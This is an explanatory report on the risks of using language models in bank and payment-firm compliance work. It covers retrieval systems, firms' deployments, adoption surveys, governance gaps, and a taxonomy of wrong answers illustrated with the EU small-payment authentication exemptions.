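# Risks of generative AI in financial regulatory compliance work

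## Compliance work in banks and payment firms, and what language models do in it

Regulatory compliance is the work a bank or payment firm does to find out which rules apply to it, follow them, and show the authorities that it has. The rules govern how firms treat customers, whom they may do business with, how much capital they hold and what they must report about suspected crime. Most of this work is reading and writing, which makes it an obvious use for generative AI (systems that produce new text or other content). The generative AI used in compliance is mostly language models, which answer questions and draft documents by generating words in sequence. About 71% of the financial firms surveyed for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) were adopting generative AI for some purpose.

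If a language model misreads a rule, the error can become written policy, and staff may apply it to thousands of customers before anyone notices. Banks have long experience of controlling models that go wrong, but they gained it on models that produce numbers rather than text.

### One rule on its way through a firm

On 7 October 2024 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks and payment firms to reimburse customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. A firm's compliance department had to take that requirement through six stages.

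A firm had to spot the change and keep following it, because the regulator first announced a maximum of £415,000 per claim, then cut it to £85,000 only weeks before the start date. A firm that missed the cut would have built its procedures around the wrong limit.

Compliance interpretation came next. This means working out what a rule requires of a firm in a given situation, such as whether the reimbursement requirement covers a payment to a foreign account (it does not) or whether a small charity counts as a customer with a right to reimbursement (it does). Rulebooks seldom put such answers in one place. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) divided 40 rulebook documents from the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre, into 13,705 passages. They note that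 the conditions on an obligation often appear in a different passage from the obligation itself, and that provisions in separate chapters can use nearly the same words but differ in scope or exemptions.

The department turns its interpretation into a list of obligations, such as paying a valid claim within five business days and splitting the cost equally between the sending and receiving firms. Each obligation needs an owner. The firm then writes policies, which set out who decides a claim and on what grounds, and controls, which prevent or catch breaches, such as a timer that warns a manager when a claim is still unpaid on the fourth day. Next, the department checks conduct, for instance by reviewing a sample of refused claims to see whether each refusal met the conditions. Finally, the firm answers any questions from the regulator and sends its claims data to the operator of the payment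 system, which monitors compliance for the regulator.

Banks usually divide responsibility for this work among three lines of defence. The business is the first line, so the staff who receive and pay the claims are responsible for the risk of getting them wrong. Risk and compliance teams are the second line, and they set policy, advise the business and check its work. Internal audit is the third line. It is independent of the other two and tests whether they are doing their jobs. The arrangement depends on the lines making different mistakes. If the compliance team drafts a policy with a language model, and the business later uses the same model to check claims against the rule, the same misreading of the rule can get past both lines.

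The reimbursement requirement also shows the difference between a detailed rule and a broad standard. The £85,000 limit and the five-day deadline are detailed rules, and it is easy to check whether a firm has kept them. But a firm may also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to the fraud, and gross negligence is a standard with no numerical test. The UK's Consumer Duty is broader still, since it requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Standards can cover cases that nobody foresaw when drafting them, but their meaning emerges slowly, through guidance, enforcement and rulings on complaints. A reader can quickly check a language model's answer about the £85,000 limit against the rule. But two experienced lawyers may disagree about gross negligence, and a reader cannot easily tell from a model's fluent answer whether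 either of them would accept it.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts existing text well, then adjust them further using examples of good answers.

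The model does not consult a rulebook in this procedure. If its training text ended in early 2024, it would probably give the British reimbursement limit as £415,000, because that was the published figure at the time. Deußer and colleagues write that a model without the source text may paraphrase provisions that do not exist or leave out binding conditions, and its tone is just as confident as when it is right.

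The usual remedy is retrieval, which means finding passages in a document store and giving them to the model before it answers. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking supervisor, ran a controlled trial of generative AI with ten banks, and its *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes the steps. The bank loads its documents and splits them into passages, preferably at logical boundaries such as contract clauses. A second model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model with the question. The answer can then cite a document and paragraph, which staff can open and read.

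Similarity of meaning is a blunt instrument when two clauses differ only in whom they exempt. Deußer and colleagues therefore combined it with ordinary keyword search, which is better at exact rule numbers and defined terms. They scaled both scores against the best result for the question and ranked each passage by

score = 0.8 × similarity of meaning + 0.2 × keyword match.

An existing model for legal text, used without further training, placed about 26% of the relevant passages among its first ten results. Keyword search alone found 68%, and combining it with the model, after further training on the rulebooks, found 77%. Even the best version missed almost a quarter of the relevant passages, so the language model could not cite them.

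Sometimes the document store doesn't contain the answer, and the right output is "I don't know". How often a model gives that output depends largely on its training. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system that answers bank customers' questions at more than 40 institutions. The team's starting model declined to answer 4.3% of 258 test questions, their trained version 12%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 20.2%. They reached 12% by making about a fifth of the training examples unanswerable. When they raised that share above 26%, the model began declining questions that the retrieved passages did answer. A compliance department that buys such a system also accepts someone else's choice about how readily it declines to answer.

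A drafting assistant takes the material it receives and returns text, while an agent can also take actions and works in a loop. *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* (Phillippi and Cui, 2026) explains the loop at the payments company Stripe using the example of dividing 10 by π. The model requests a calculator. The software pauses the model, runs the calculator and inserts the result into the text. The model then continues, either requesting another tool or giving its final answer. Because the software supplies the result, the model cannot invent one, although it can still misread it. In compliance work, the tools are mostly database queries and searches of company registers, but they can also include commands to close an alert or release a payment.

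Firms use the word "agentic" loosely. OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data*, from the Singapore bank's 2025 annual report, describes a move from AI as an assistant to AI that carries out tasks on its own within set limits. Its example is a system that prepares a report for bankers to review. A system's permissions are a better guide to its risk than whether its owner calls it agentic.

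### Why a credit score is easier to check

A credit-scoring model uses facts about a borrower to estimate the chance of default within a year, say 3%. A year later, the bank can count how many of the borrowers who scored 3% defaulted. If 6% did, the model understated the risk by half, and the bank can investigate which borrowers this affected and when it began.

A bank may never learn whether a memo on a customer's gross negligence was right. A supervisor may object to it some years later, or an ombudsman may overturn the decision that rested on it, but it is also possible that nobody will ever review it, so a lack of objections is not evidence that it was right. The wording of the prompt matters too. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) found that small changes to a prompt could alter the output significantly, and that banks had trouble working out why a prompt succeeded on one occasion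 and failed on another.

The two kinds of system also differ in their engineering. Stripe first tried to run its agent on the infrastructure that served its numerical models, but soon gave up. Phillippi and Cui explain that those models return a number or a yes-or-no value within milliseconds, while an agent may spend minutes waiting for tools and produces annotated text with no fixed form.

Some compliance tasks fall in between. A system that sorts possible sanctions matches into true and false returns a category, which a firm can compare with its investigators' decisions. But those decisions are judgements that may be mistaken, rather than events like a default.

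### Compliance uses, ordered by consequence

The same model can both summarise documents and close alerts. The table orders the uses by how directly an error reaches a customer or an authority.

| Use | Typical task | If an error goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching and summarising | Collecting records on a new customer | Staff work from a missing or false fact |
| Interpreting | Answering whether a rule covers a product | Staff follow a requirement that does not exist, or ignore one that does |
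| Drafting | Writing a policy, a customer file or a reply to a supervisor | The firm puts its name to a false statement |
| Judging | Proposing whether an alert deserves investigation | A criminal passes, or an innocent customer comes under suspicion |
| Acting | Closing the alert, or releasing or blocking the payment | The effect occurs before anyone has looked |

OCBC's HELIOS platform is a recent example of searching and summarising (OCBC, 2026). It gathers and checks information on wealthy prospective customers, and flags what is missing, before a banker first contacts them. The bank says opening an account takes 15 business days, against an industry median of about six weeks. Staff remain responsible for review and decisions. HELIOS also assesses risk, and the compliance function will use it to refer promising prospects to bankers. This referral role is in tension with the three lines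 of defence, because compliance, as the second line, would have a reason to want its own leads approved.

BBVA, a Spanish bank, used one of its early tools for interpretation. Nine of its lawyers help branch managers in Spain with more than 40,000 legal queries from customers a year. According to BBVA, the team loaded product documents and internal and external rules into a customised version of ChatGPT. OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT, says the tool drafts the answers. A person reviews every answer before it goes to a branch, but the volume limits the time for review. Each lawyer would have to handle roughly 20 queries per working day, which leaves under 25 minutes for each query if they did nothing else. BBVA reports faster replies and better first responses but does not report an error rate.

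Drafting has produced the most striking time savings. Bank of Singapore (2025), OCBC's private bank, cut the time to write source-of-wealth reports, which explain how a client came by their money, from ten days to one hour. Bankers still revise the drafts and send them to internal review teams, as The Straits Times (2025) reported, so the one-hour figure covers preparation, not approval. In the Hong Kong trials, HKMA recorded 30–80% less preparation time for case narratives and suspicious transaction reports, the local form of the suspicious activity report, which a firm files confidentially with the authorities when it suspects financial crime. Amazon's finance technology team also uses retrieval and a language model to prepare responses to regulators' inquiries, according to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business. The system expands acronyms and tersely worded questions before it searches.

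Stripe uses AI agents to help its analysts make judgements in compliance reviews. The analysts had been spending up to 80% of their time collecting documents from scattered systems. Stripe broke each review into small questions, and an agent now researches some of them in advance and proposes answers. A human reviewer must still answer every question, and only the reviewed answers feed into later ones, which stops an early mistake by the agent from spreading unseen. Phillippi and Cui report that median handling time fell by 26% and that reviewers rated over 96% of the agents' output helpful. That rating doesn't measure whether the output was correct, and it comes from reviewers whose judgement the agents' research may have swayed.

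Amazon lets AI agents decide some sanctions cases. The company is not a bank but must obey the same sanctions laws, and it screens about two billion transactions a day. Matching software and conventional machine learning remove most false matches, and agents investigate the rest by comparing names, addresses and identity documents. Amazon writes that agents now automate the decision for over 60% of the volume, and that people take the cases the agents cannot settle. It calls such cases rare, which is hard to reconcile with a figure that could leave nearly 40% of the volume unautomated. Early versions skipped the address check whenever two names looked dissimilar. Amazon then set the order of the main steps in software, so that the system cannot make a final recommendation until every check has returned a result.

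There is less evidence from banks for this last use. RegTech Analyst's *AI agents drive automation in financial crime compliance*, a trade-press article about the software company WorkFusion, reports that the company's agent handles about 65% of sanctions-hit reviews at Valley National Bank in the United States. The agent decides payment alerts in real time, so a payment it wrongly clears could leave the bank before an investigator opens the case.

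## What surveys show about use

Stripe, OCBC and the other firms described above chose to publicise their systems, so their accounts do not show how common such systems are. Surveys suggest that fewer than half of financial firms use AI of any kind for regulatory compliance, and that most of those are still at the pilot stage. There is almost no data on how many firms ask a language model what a rule means.

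### How many firms use it for compliance

The broadest survey is by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre that had support from the UK government. Between October 2025 and January 2026 it collected answers from 352 financial firms, 130 regulators and 146 companies that sell AI. Among the financial firms, 71% reported adopting generative AI, a figure that includes firms that had only begun a pilot. Adoption was slightly higher among traditional institutions such as banks and insurers (75%) than among fintechs, which are younger, technology-based firms (69%).

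A firm can count as an adopter in this sense while spending little on AI. Of the 149 fintechs that disclosed their spending, 45% spent less than $10,000 a year, roughly the price of a few dozen chatbot subscriptions.

The centre also asked about 28 specific tasks. For regulatory compliance, 14% of firms (48) had fully deployed AI and another 27% (90) were piloting or developing it. The combined share was 41%, compared with 79% for process automation, the most common use. It was 52% for customer identity checks and anti-money-laundering controls, which the centre counted separately. Among firms with advanced AI programmes, 63% used AI for regulatory compliance, compared with 34% of other firms.

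These task figures cover all kinds of AI, including the conventional machine learning that banks used long before ChatGPT. So at most 41% of these firms knowingly used generative AI for regulatory compliance, and the real share is probably lower.

Payment firms are harder to pick out because the centre's adoption figures compare fintechs with traditional institutions, not payment firms with banks. The closest figures are for payment monitoring, where 62% of fintechs and 41% of traditional institutions used AI. Much of that AI is probably conventional software that scores transactions for fraud.

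One industry survey does separate generative AI by compliance task. For Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), the research firm put questions online to compliance, risk and technology staff at 125 banks. It worked with Hawk, a company that sells AI for detecting financial crime. Respondents named the techniques their bank used in each area:

| Area | Generative AI | AI agents |
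|---|---|---|
| Sanctions screening | 44% | 14% |
| Monitoring transactions for money laundering | 44% | 11% |
| Regulatory reporting | 38% | 4% |
| Case management and investigations | 35% | 21% |

These figures overstate the share of banks with a working system. In regulatory reporting, 59% of respondents said their bank used machine learning, but only 52% said their bank had begun exploring AI there as an organisation. The other 48% either did not use AI for reporting or left its use to individuals. The technique figures must therefore either include occasional use by individuals or exclude banks that use no AI. In either case, fewer than 38% of banks had put generative AI into their regular reporting process.

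Larger banks also seem to be adopting AI more slowly in compliance than in other business areas. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (July 2026) draws on a survey of 135 senior leaders at large banks, covering ten business areas. AI was more likely to be in full use in customer service, IT and marketing, while legal and compliance departments were more likely to be running trials. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, but it has no obvious reason to understate use in compliance.

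None of these three surveys has a category for interpreting rules. A bank whose lawyers ask a chatbot whether a rule covers a new product might tick "regulatory compliance" on the Cambridge list, but could as easily tick "legal" or "data and knowledge management". Deloitte's survey groups this activity with everything else the legal and compliance department does. Chartis asked about regulatory reporting, which includes preparing figures and forms that require little interpretation. BBVA's legal assistant shows that at least one bank uses AI to interpret rules, but the surveys don't measure how many others have a similar tool.

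### Why the headline figures differ

Published figures for AI use in finance range from about a third of institutions to nearly all of them. Wolters Kluwer's *Q1 2026 banking compliance AI trend report* (2026) reports that 31.8% of 148 institutions had AI or machine learning in production. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports that the software supplier Finastra found AI in use at all but 1% of UK financial firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and 86% of its 196 respondents used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

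| Survey | Sponsor's position | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, April 2026 | University centre | 352 firms worldwide | Firms at least piloting generative AI | 71% |
| Same | Same | Same | Firms with any AI fully deployed for regulatory compliance | 14% |
| Bank of England and FCA, October 2026 | Supervise the respondents | 196 UK firms | Firms using any AI | 86% |
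| Same | Same | Same | AI systems that are generative | 56% |
| Chartis Research, 2025 | Partner sells financial crime AI | 125 banks | Banks naming generative AI in regulatory reporting | 38% |
| Deloitte, July 2026 | Sells governance advice | 135 leaders at large banks | Bank employees using AI weekly | 63% |
| Wolters Kluwer, February 2026 | Sells compliance software | 148 institutions | Institutions with any AI in production | 31.8% |

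Much of the difference between survey estimates comes from whether they count pilots. Wolters Kluwer's figure would rise to about 61% if it included the 29.1% of institutions that were piloting AI. According to the Chartis summary, nearly all banks now deploy AI in some form, but only 22% of respondents described AI as operational or used at scale across their bank, and another 48% were testing it. Vendors benefit from the impression that everyone else has already bought AI, so headlines tend to use the broader count.

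It also matters whether a survey counts firms or systems. A bank with 200 AI systems and a lender with two count equally in the 86%, but the bank counts a hundred times as much in the 56%. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of the systems in the UK data, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer. The 56% therefore depends heavily on what a few large institutions have built or bought. About 31% of the systems were in operations and IT, and no other area had more than 11%. Unless firms classified their compliance tools under operations and IT, compliance makes up at most about a ninth of the total.

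Respondents also chose whether to take part. The Cambridge centre distributed its questionnaire through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and it warns that firms already engaged with AI may have been more likely to answer. The UK survey was also voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's client briefing *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. Firms that don't use AI have little reason to complete a long questionnaire about it. This bias probably inflates all these figures, though nobody can say by how much.

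The share of UK firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators caution that the respondents and the scope changed between surveys. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* gives the 2024 sample as 118 firms. Changes in the sample cannot easily explain the large shift towards generative AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, made up 17% of AI uses. Two years later, generative AI made up 56% of systems. The two categories overlap heavily but are not identical.

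Deloitte reports that the share of bank employees using AI every week doubled in a year, from 30% to 63%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier one covers workers across financial services and the later one covers large banks, so some of the apparent growth may come from the difference between the two groups.

### Governance and testing

UK firms use agents widely but give them little autonomy. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Agents could act within predefined rules at 46% of firms, needed human approval for certain actions at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive steps such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. However, an agent that closes sanctions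 alerts under a fixed procedure would count as acting within predefined rules, and it could do considerable harm if the procedure were wrong.

Firms have written AI policies faster than they have built checks. In the same group, 94% had firmwide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported periodic reviews and leakage testing, which looks for confidential data escaping through a system. The true shares may be lower, because these firms were answering their own supervisors and had good reason to present their controls well.

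Monitoring is harder when another company built the system. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms rated as most material. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Most (81%) relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. When asked about governance, 54% cited the difficulty of applying model risk management to vendors' models. Model risk management consists of the policies, testing and oversight that banks use to control models that might be wrong or misused, and it works best when the bank can inspect the model it is testing.

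A bank must also know which AI systems it has. According to Deloitte, 72% of large banks had fewer than half of their AI uses in a central register. If a compliance assistant is missing from the register, the people responsible for testing it may never see it. Only 44% of the banks monitored the risks of AI agents from design through daily use, and 15% gave all staff regularly refreshed training in AI governance.

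Deloitte scored each bank's governance and judged that 87% had room to improve. It also calculated that a score ten points higher was associated with revenue growth ten percentage points faster. Deloitte sells governance advice, so it has a commercial interest in that result. An association among 135 banks also cannot show that better governance caused the growth, since well-run banks may do well at both. The figures on registers and training are more useful because they describe particular practices and do not depend on Deloitte's scoring.

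In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 70% of firms counted hallucination (generated content that is false or unsupported by any source) and other unreliable outputs among the main risks of AI. Firms and regulators differed more over who should be responsible for the consequences. The most common view among regulators (38%) was that the regulated firm is primarily responsible. Only 18% of firms agreed, while 35% wanted responsibility decided case by case.

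The regulators had less experience with the technology than the firms they oversee. About half (52%) were at least piloting generative AI in their own work, and 28% were at least piloting agents, compared with 52% of firms for agents. When asked about overseeing AI, 68% named limited internal expertise as their main constraint. Nearly half had no plans to start collecting data within two years on which outside AI suppliers their firms depend on. For now, many supervisors will learn about a bank's AI mostly from what the bank chooses to tell them.

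### Unapproved use by staff

"Shadow AI" is the use of AI tools without formal approval or oversight, such as a compliance officer pasting a draft policy into a personal chatbot account. A survey that asks a senior manager which systems the firm has deployed is unlikely to capture this use, because banks cannot report what they do not know about.

Chartis Research came closest to measuring unapproved use of AI, because it asked staff about their own habits. Of its 125 respondents, 61% used AI at work with their bank's encouragement, 6% used it although their bank had no clear position, and 1%, or about one person, used it although their bank discouraged it. The question probably missed a lot of unapproved use. Compliance professionals have an obvious reason not to admit to breaking a policy, and someone whose bank encourages AI may still prefer a tool that the bank has not approved.

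There is more evidence on the cost of shadow AI than on how common it is. Deloitte cites research on data breaches in which the average cost was $670,000 higher when shadow AI was present. That figure covers leaked information but not errors such as an employee putting a wrong answer from an unapproved chatbot into a policy, which would leave no breach to investigate.

Interpreting rules is probably the easiest compliance task to do this way, because an employee needs only the published text and a browser. Closing an alert requires access to the bank's systems, and drafting a suspicious activity report requires customer records. The 41% ceiling from the Cambridge survey does not apply to this kind of use, because the managers who answered may not have known about it.

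## Kinds of wrong compliance answer and their causes

An employee who asks a chatbot about a rule can get at least eight kinds of wrong answer. Most look alike, as a confidently worded paragraph with an article number at the end, but their causes differ, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, any of the eight can occur when an employee asks when a firm may skip strong customer authentication for a small European payment.

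### The small-payment rule

Strong customer authentication means confirming a payer's identity with at least two of the following: something the payer knows (a PIN), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). EU law requires it for most electronic payments, but *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets firms skip it for some small payments. Article 11 covers contactless payments in shops, and Article 16 covers remote payments, such as online purchases.

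| Limit | Contactless (Article 11) | Remote (Article 16) |
|---|---|---|
| This payment | €50 | €30 |
| Total of previous payments since the last authentication | €150 | €100 |
| Number of payments since the last authentication | Five | Five previous payments |

The regulation joins these three conditions with an "and" followed by an "or". The sensible reading is that the payment must meet the first condition and at least one of the other two. Under the other reading, a €5,000 online payment would be exempt if the customer had made only a few payments since last authenticating, which makes no sense in an article on "low-value transactions".

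A €40 contactless payment can therefore qualify, while a €40 online payment is too large for Article 16. The firm may still be able to skip authentication for the online payment under Article 18, which covers remote payments with a low risk of fraud. That exemption applies only if the firm's fraud rate is low enough, the amount is under a threshold in the annex, and a real-time check finds nothing suspicious.

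These limits still applied at the beginning of December 2026, but the EU is replacing the law behind them. The law firm A&L Goodbody's guide to the new Payment Services Regulation, *PSD3 and PSR* (2026), says that the EU's European Banking Authority (EBA) must write new standards to replace the 2018 regulation. The firm expects the broad categories of exemption to remain but the thresholds to change, possibly with different limits for consumers and businesses. A European Parliament committee approved the new law on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the law would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in the second half of 2028.

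### Eight ways to get it wrong

*FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes four of the eight errors. When language models answered questions about EU financial rules, they cited the wrong law, the wrong article or a version that was not in force, or they invented text.

An answer uses the wrong law when it relies on legislation that does not govern the firm or the payment. This mistake is easy to make because the UK kept its own version of the regulation when it left the EU, with the same number and title. The UK government's legislation website publishes this version as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). It requires a customer who checks a balance online to authenticate again after 90 days, compared with 180 days in the EU version. A French firm cannot rely on the UK text, and even for a British firm its €50 contactless limit may be out of date, because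 the website warns that the text lacks any amendments by the Financial Conduct Authority.

An answer can cite the right law but use an article that covers a different case. For example, an answer might say, "A €40 online payment needs no authentication, because Article 11 allows up to €50." The firm is subject to Article 11 and the figure is accurate, but the article covers contactless payments.

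A wrong-version answer cites the right provision but uses a version that is not in force on the relevant date. The EU amended the regulation in 2022, so an answer that still gives the EU period for balance checks as 90 days relies on superseded text. The opposite mistake is to apply the new Payment Services Regulation in December 2026, before it is law. Its progress toward becoming law is also easy to get wrong. In *Two EU sites, two clocks*, Berryman (2026) noted that Parliament's website still listed the Council's position as awaited after the Council, which represents the member states, had adopted it on 29 October. The Portugal Brief, which discloses that it writes with AI tools, dates the adoption to 5 November.

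Invented text appears in no version of any law. For example, a model might write that "Article 16a exempts online donations of up to €75". The regulation has no Article 16a, but it does have an Article 10a, so the number looks plausible.

An unsupported claim cites a real and relevant article that does not contain it. An example is "Under Article 16, a firm need not monitor small online payments for fraud." This is wrong because Article 2 requires fraud monitoring for the exemptions in general, including the one in Article 16. The claim looks like the result of a careful comparison because Article 11 explicitly makes its exemption conditional on Article 2, and Article 16 does not.

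An omission leaves out a condition or exception that changes the result, even though everything in the answer is true. "Online payments of up to €30 can skip authentication" omits the limits on the total value and number of such payments. A firm that built its software on this answer would let a thief with stolen card details make any number of €29 purchases. With the limits, the thief could make at most six, worth €174, before having to authenticate. An omission can also make an answer too strict. "A €40 online payment always needs authentication" leaves out Article 18 and Article 13, the latter of which covers payees on the customer's list of trusted recipients.

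Unwarranted certainty means giving a definite answer where the rule is unclear. Suppose a firm limits contactless payments by number and wants to know how many a customer can make before authenticating. For online payments, Article 16 limits the number of *previous* payments to five, so a sixth can go through. Article 11's limit for contactless payments is also five but omits the word "previous", so it is unclear whether the current payment counts. A model that answers "five" or "six" without mentioning this doubt hides a decision that the firm's lawyers should make.

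Finally, a model may give different answers to the same question. The product team might get one answer on Monday and the audit team another on Tuesday. Each answer may be defensible, but the firm cannot apply both.

### How the errors arise

Without retrieval, a model answers from what it learned in training. Suppose it has written "a remote payment can skip authentication if the amount does not exceed EUR" and must choose the next number. In its training text, both 30 and 50 follow almost identical words, so it might give 30 a probability of 60%, 50 a probability of 30%, and other numbers the remaining 10%. If the software picks 50, the answer has the limit from the wrong article, and if it picks 35, the answer has an invented threshold. A model can give the wrong law or the wrong version for the same reason, because the British and European texts share most of their wording, as do the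 old and new ones. Retrieval helps most with these errors because it gives the model the correct text.

Retrieving documents before answering is less effective against unsupported claims. The model still writes both the claim and its citation one token at a time, and nothing checks that the cited article supports the claim. Rakhmasari and colleagues point to earlier research in which commercial search engines retrieved documents first and still often attached citations that did not support their claims. Training can make this worse, because a model can learn what a well-sourced answer looks like without learning to check the sources. When the team trained a model to imitate good answers, it cited three times as many provisions, but most of the citations had no support.

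Retrieval can also cause omissions, depending on where the software splits the rulebook. If it splits Article 16 after the first condition, one passage allows online payments of up to €30 to skip authentication. The next passage contains the €100 and five-payment limits but not the opening sentence that makes them conditions of the exemption. A search may find only the first passage, and the model then summarizes it accurately but leaves out the other limits. Splitting the rulebook between articles solves this problem for Article 16, which is short, but not for exceptions in other articles.

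A filter can remove those exceptions even when the search has found them. Deußer and colleagues discard passages that score below 0.7 for relevance. If the score falls by more than 0.2 from one passage to the next, they also discard the rest of the list. Filtering is reasonable because irrelevant passages can mislead a model. But if Article 16 scores 0.95 for the question about a €40 online payment and Article 18 comes next with 0.72, the drop of 0.23 makes the filter remove Article 18, an exemption that might apply.

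Cross-references cause omissions too. Article 11 depends on Article 2, which lists stolen credentials, malware and known fraud scenarios. Those terms have little in common with a question about a €40 payment, so a search is unlikely to rank Article 2 highly. A lawyer would follow the reference, and developers can program a system to do the same by fetching every provision that a retrieved passage refers to. This doesn't help when there is no reference, and Article 16 doesn't refer to Article 18. Article 18 also requires the firm's own fraud rate, which no rulebook contains, so searching the law can't show whether the firm may use the exemption.

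An outdated document store leads to answers from the wrong version of a regulation. If a firm loaded the regulation in early 2022 and never replaced it, its assistant will give 90 days for balance checks and link to the old passage as proof. Such an answer may be more dangerous than one from memory, because a reader who follows the link will find that the passage supports it. The assistant will also give outdated €30 and €50 limits if the new standards change them and the firm does not update its store.

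Deleting old versions does not fully solve the problem, because a complaint about a payment in 2021 depends on the rules in force in 2021. Each passage needs a start date, an end date if there is one, and a jurisdiction, so that the software can exclude the wrong versions before it searches. Keeping these labels accurate can be a lot of work. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, built a test from Indian financial rules in which chains of amendments stretch over decades. Finding the current rule means working out which circular replaced which, and some of the test questions are about which version was in force at a given time.

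Some wrong answers start with a false premise in the prompt. An employee might write "Draft a paragraph explaining why our €40 online payments qualify for the small-payment exemption". The payments do not qualify, but developers train models to follow instructions, and a model can easily comply by citing the €50 limit in Article 11. Retrieval helps only if it finds a passage that contradicts the premise and the model gives that passage more weight than the instruction. "Does any exemption cover a €40 online payment, and under what conditions?" is a safer prompt because it does not assume that an exemption applies.

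Developers' standing instructions to a system can have the same effect. Deußer and colleagues instructed their models to combine every obligation in the retrieved passages into one coherent answer. This guards against omissions, but when a search returns both Article 11 and Article 16, it could lead the model to blend two rules that a firm must keep apart. Some of their prompts also included a worked example of a question that the passages did not answer, to show the model how to respond.

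Unwarranted certainty, by contrast, starts with ambiguity in the law itself. If the document store contains only the regulation, retrieval returns the ambiguous sentence with nothing to resolve it. Adding official interpretations to the store helps. Firms can send the EBA questions about particular provisions, and Rakhmasari and colleagues collected 1,868 of these with the agency's written answers. Where the EBA has not addressed an ambiguity, the assistant should say that the text is unclear. Accuracy tests may not show whether it does. Pall, for example, kept only questions with a single unambiguous answer, which makes scoring fair but excludes unclear rules.

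Different answers to the same question come partly from random sampling. With the probabilities in the earlier example, the software would write €30 in about six runs out of ten and €50 in about three. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Deußer and colleagues and Pall both generated their answers at zero. A temperature of zero makes repeated answers much more alike, but not more accurate. If 50 were the most probable number, the software would give the wrong limit every time. The answer can also change when someone rewords the question or the supplier updates the model. Retrieval reduces the variation by making the correct number far more probable, though it helps less where the rule can be read in two ways.

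### Which errors are hardest to notice, and what they could cost

The table lists the errors from easiest to hardest to notice for a reviewer who has one answer and its citations. The order is a judgement based on what the reviewer would have to do, not a measurement. The last column assumes that nobody notices the error and the firm builds the answer into its payment software or policies.

| Error | How a reviewer could notice it | Does retrieval help? | Possible cost in the small-payment example |
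|---|---|---|---|
| Invented text | Look up the article | Usually | High if the invented limit is too generous |
| Wrong article | Read the article's heading | Often, but similar articles can still cause confusion | High: online payments between €30 and €50 skip authentication without a valid exemption |
| Wrong law | Check the jurisdiction as well as the number and title | Only if the store labels jurisdictions | Medium: one country's limits apply in another |
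| Unsupported claim | Compare the claim with the exact wording | A little, because the reviewer can open the source | High: the firm stops monitoring small online payments |
| Wrong version | Check the dates in an official source | Only if the store is current and has dates | Low now, but high if the new standards lower the limits |
| Unwarranted certainty | Recognise that the wording has two readings | Only if the store contains an official answer | Low: one contactless payment too many or too few |
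| Omission | Know that another condition or exception exists | Sometimes, but splitting and filtering can cause it | High: no limit on repeated small payments |
| Different answers | Ask the question again | Partly | Medium: two teams apply different limits |

Whether a wrong answer is too strict or too lenient matters as much as the kind of error. If it is too strict, customers must authenticate more often than necessary, and some will abandon their purchases. If it is too lenient, the firm breaks the law on every payment that wrongly skips authentication and makes fraud easier. Penalties will also rise in many countries. According to A&L Goodbody, the maximum fine for a company under the new EU regime will be 10% of annual net turnover.

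Different answers to the same question come last in the table because a reviewer who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with. This error is easy to find in testing, though, since a firm can ask the system the same question 20 times and count the different answers. Omissions are a more serious problem. Every sentence in the answer may be true and every link may lead to the right article, so a reviewer who checks only what is on the page will approve it. To find the omission, a reviewer must already know the rule or read the neighbouring articles as well as the cited one. This extra reading takes up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

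## Tests of accuracy on financial rules

In published tests, the accuracy of language models on regulatory questions ranges from poor to about 90%, depending mostly on which model the researchers tested and whether it could see the text of the rule. The best results come from a test on the EU's AI Act, which is not a financial rule but resembles the laws that compliance departments read. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the Act to several systems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered about 89% of them fully correctly. GPT-5.5 dates from the second quarter of 2026 and is the newest model in the tests described here, although developers have released stronger ones since.

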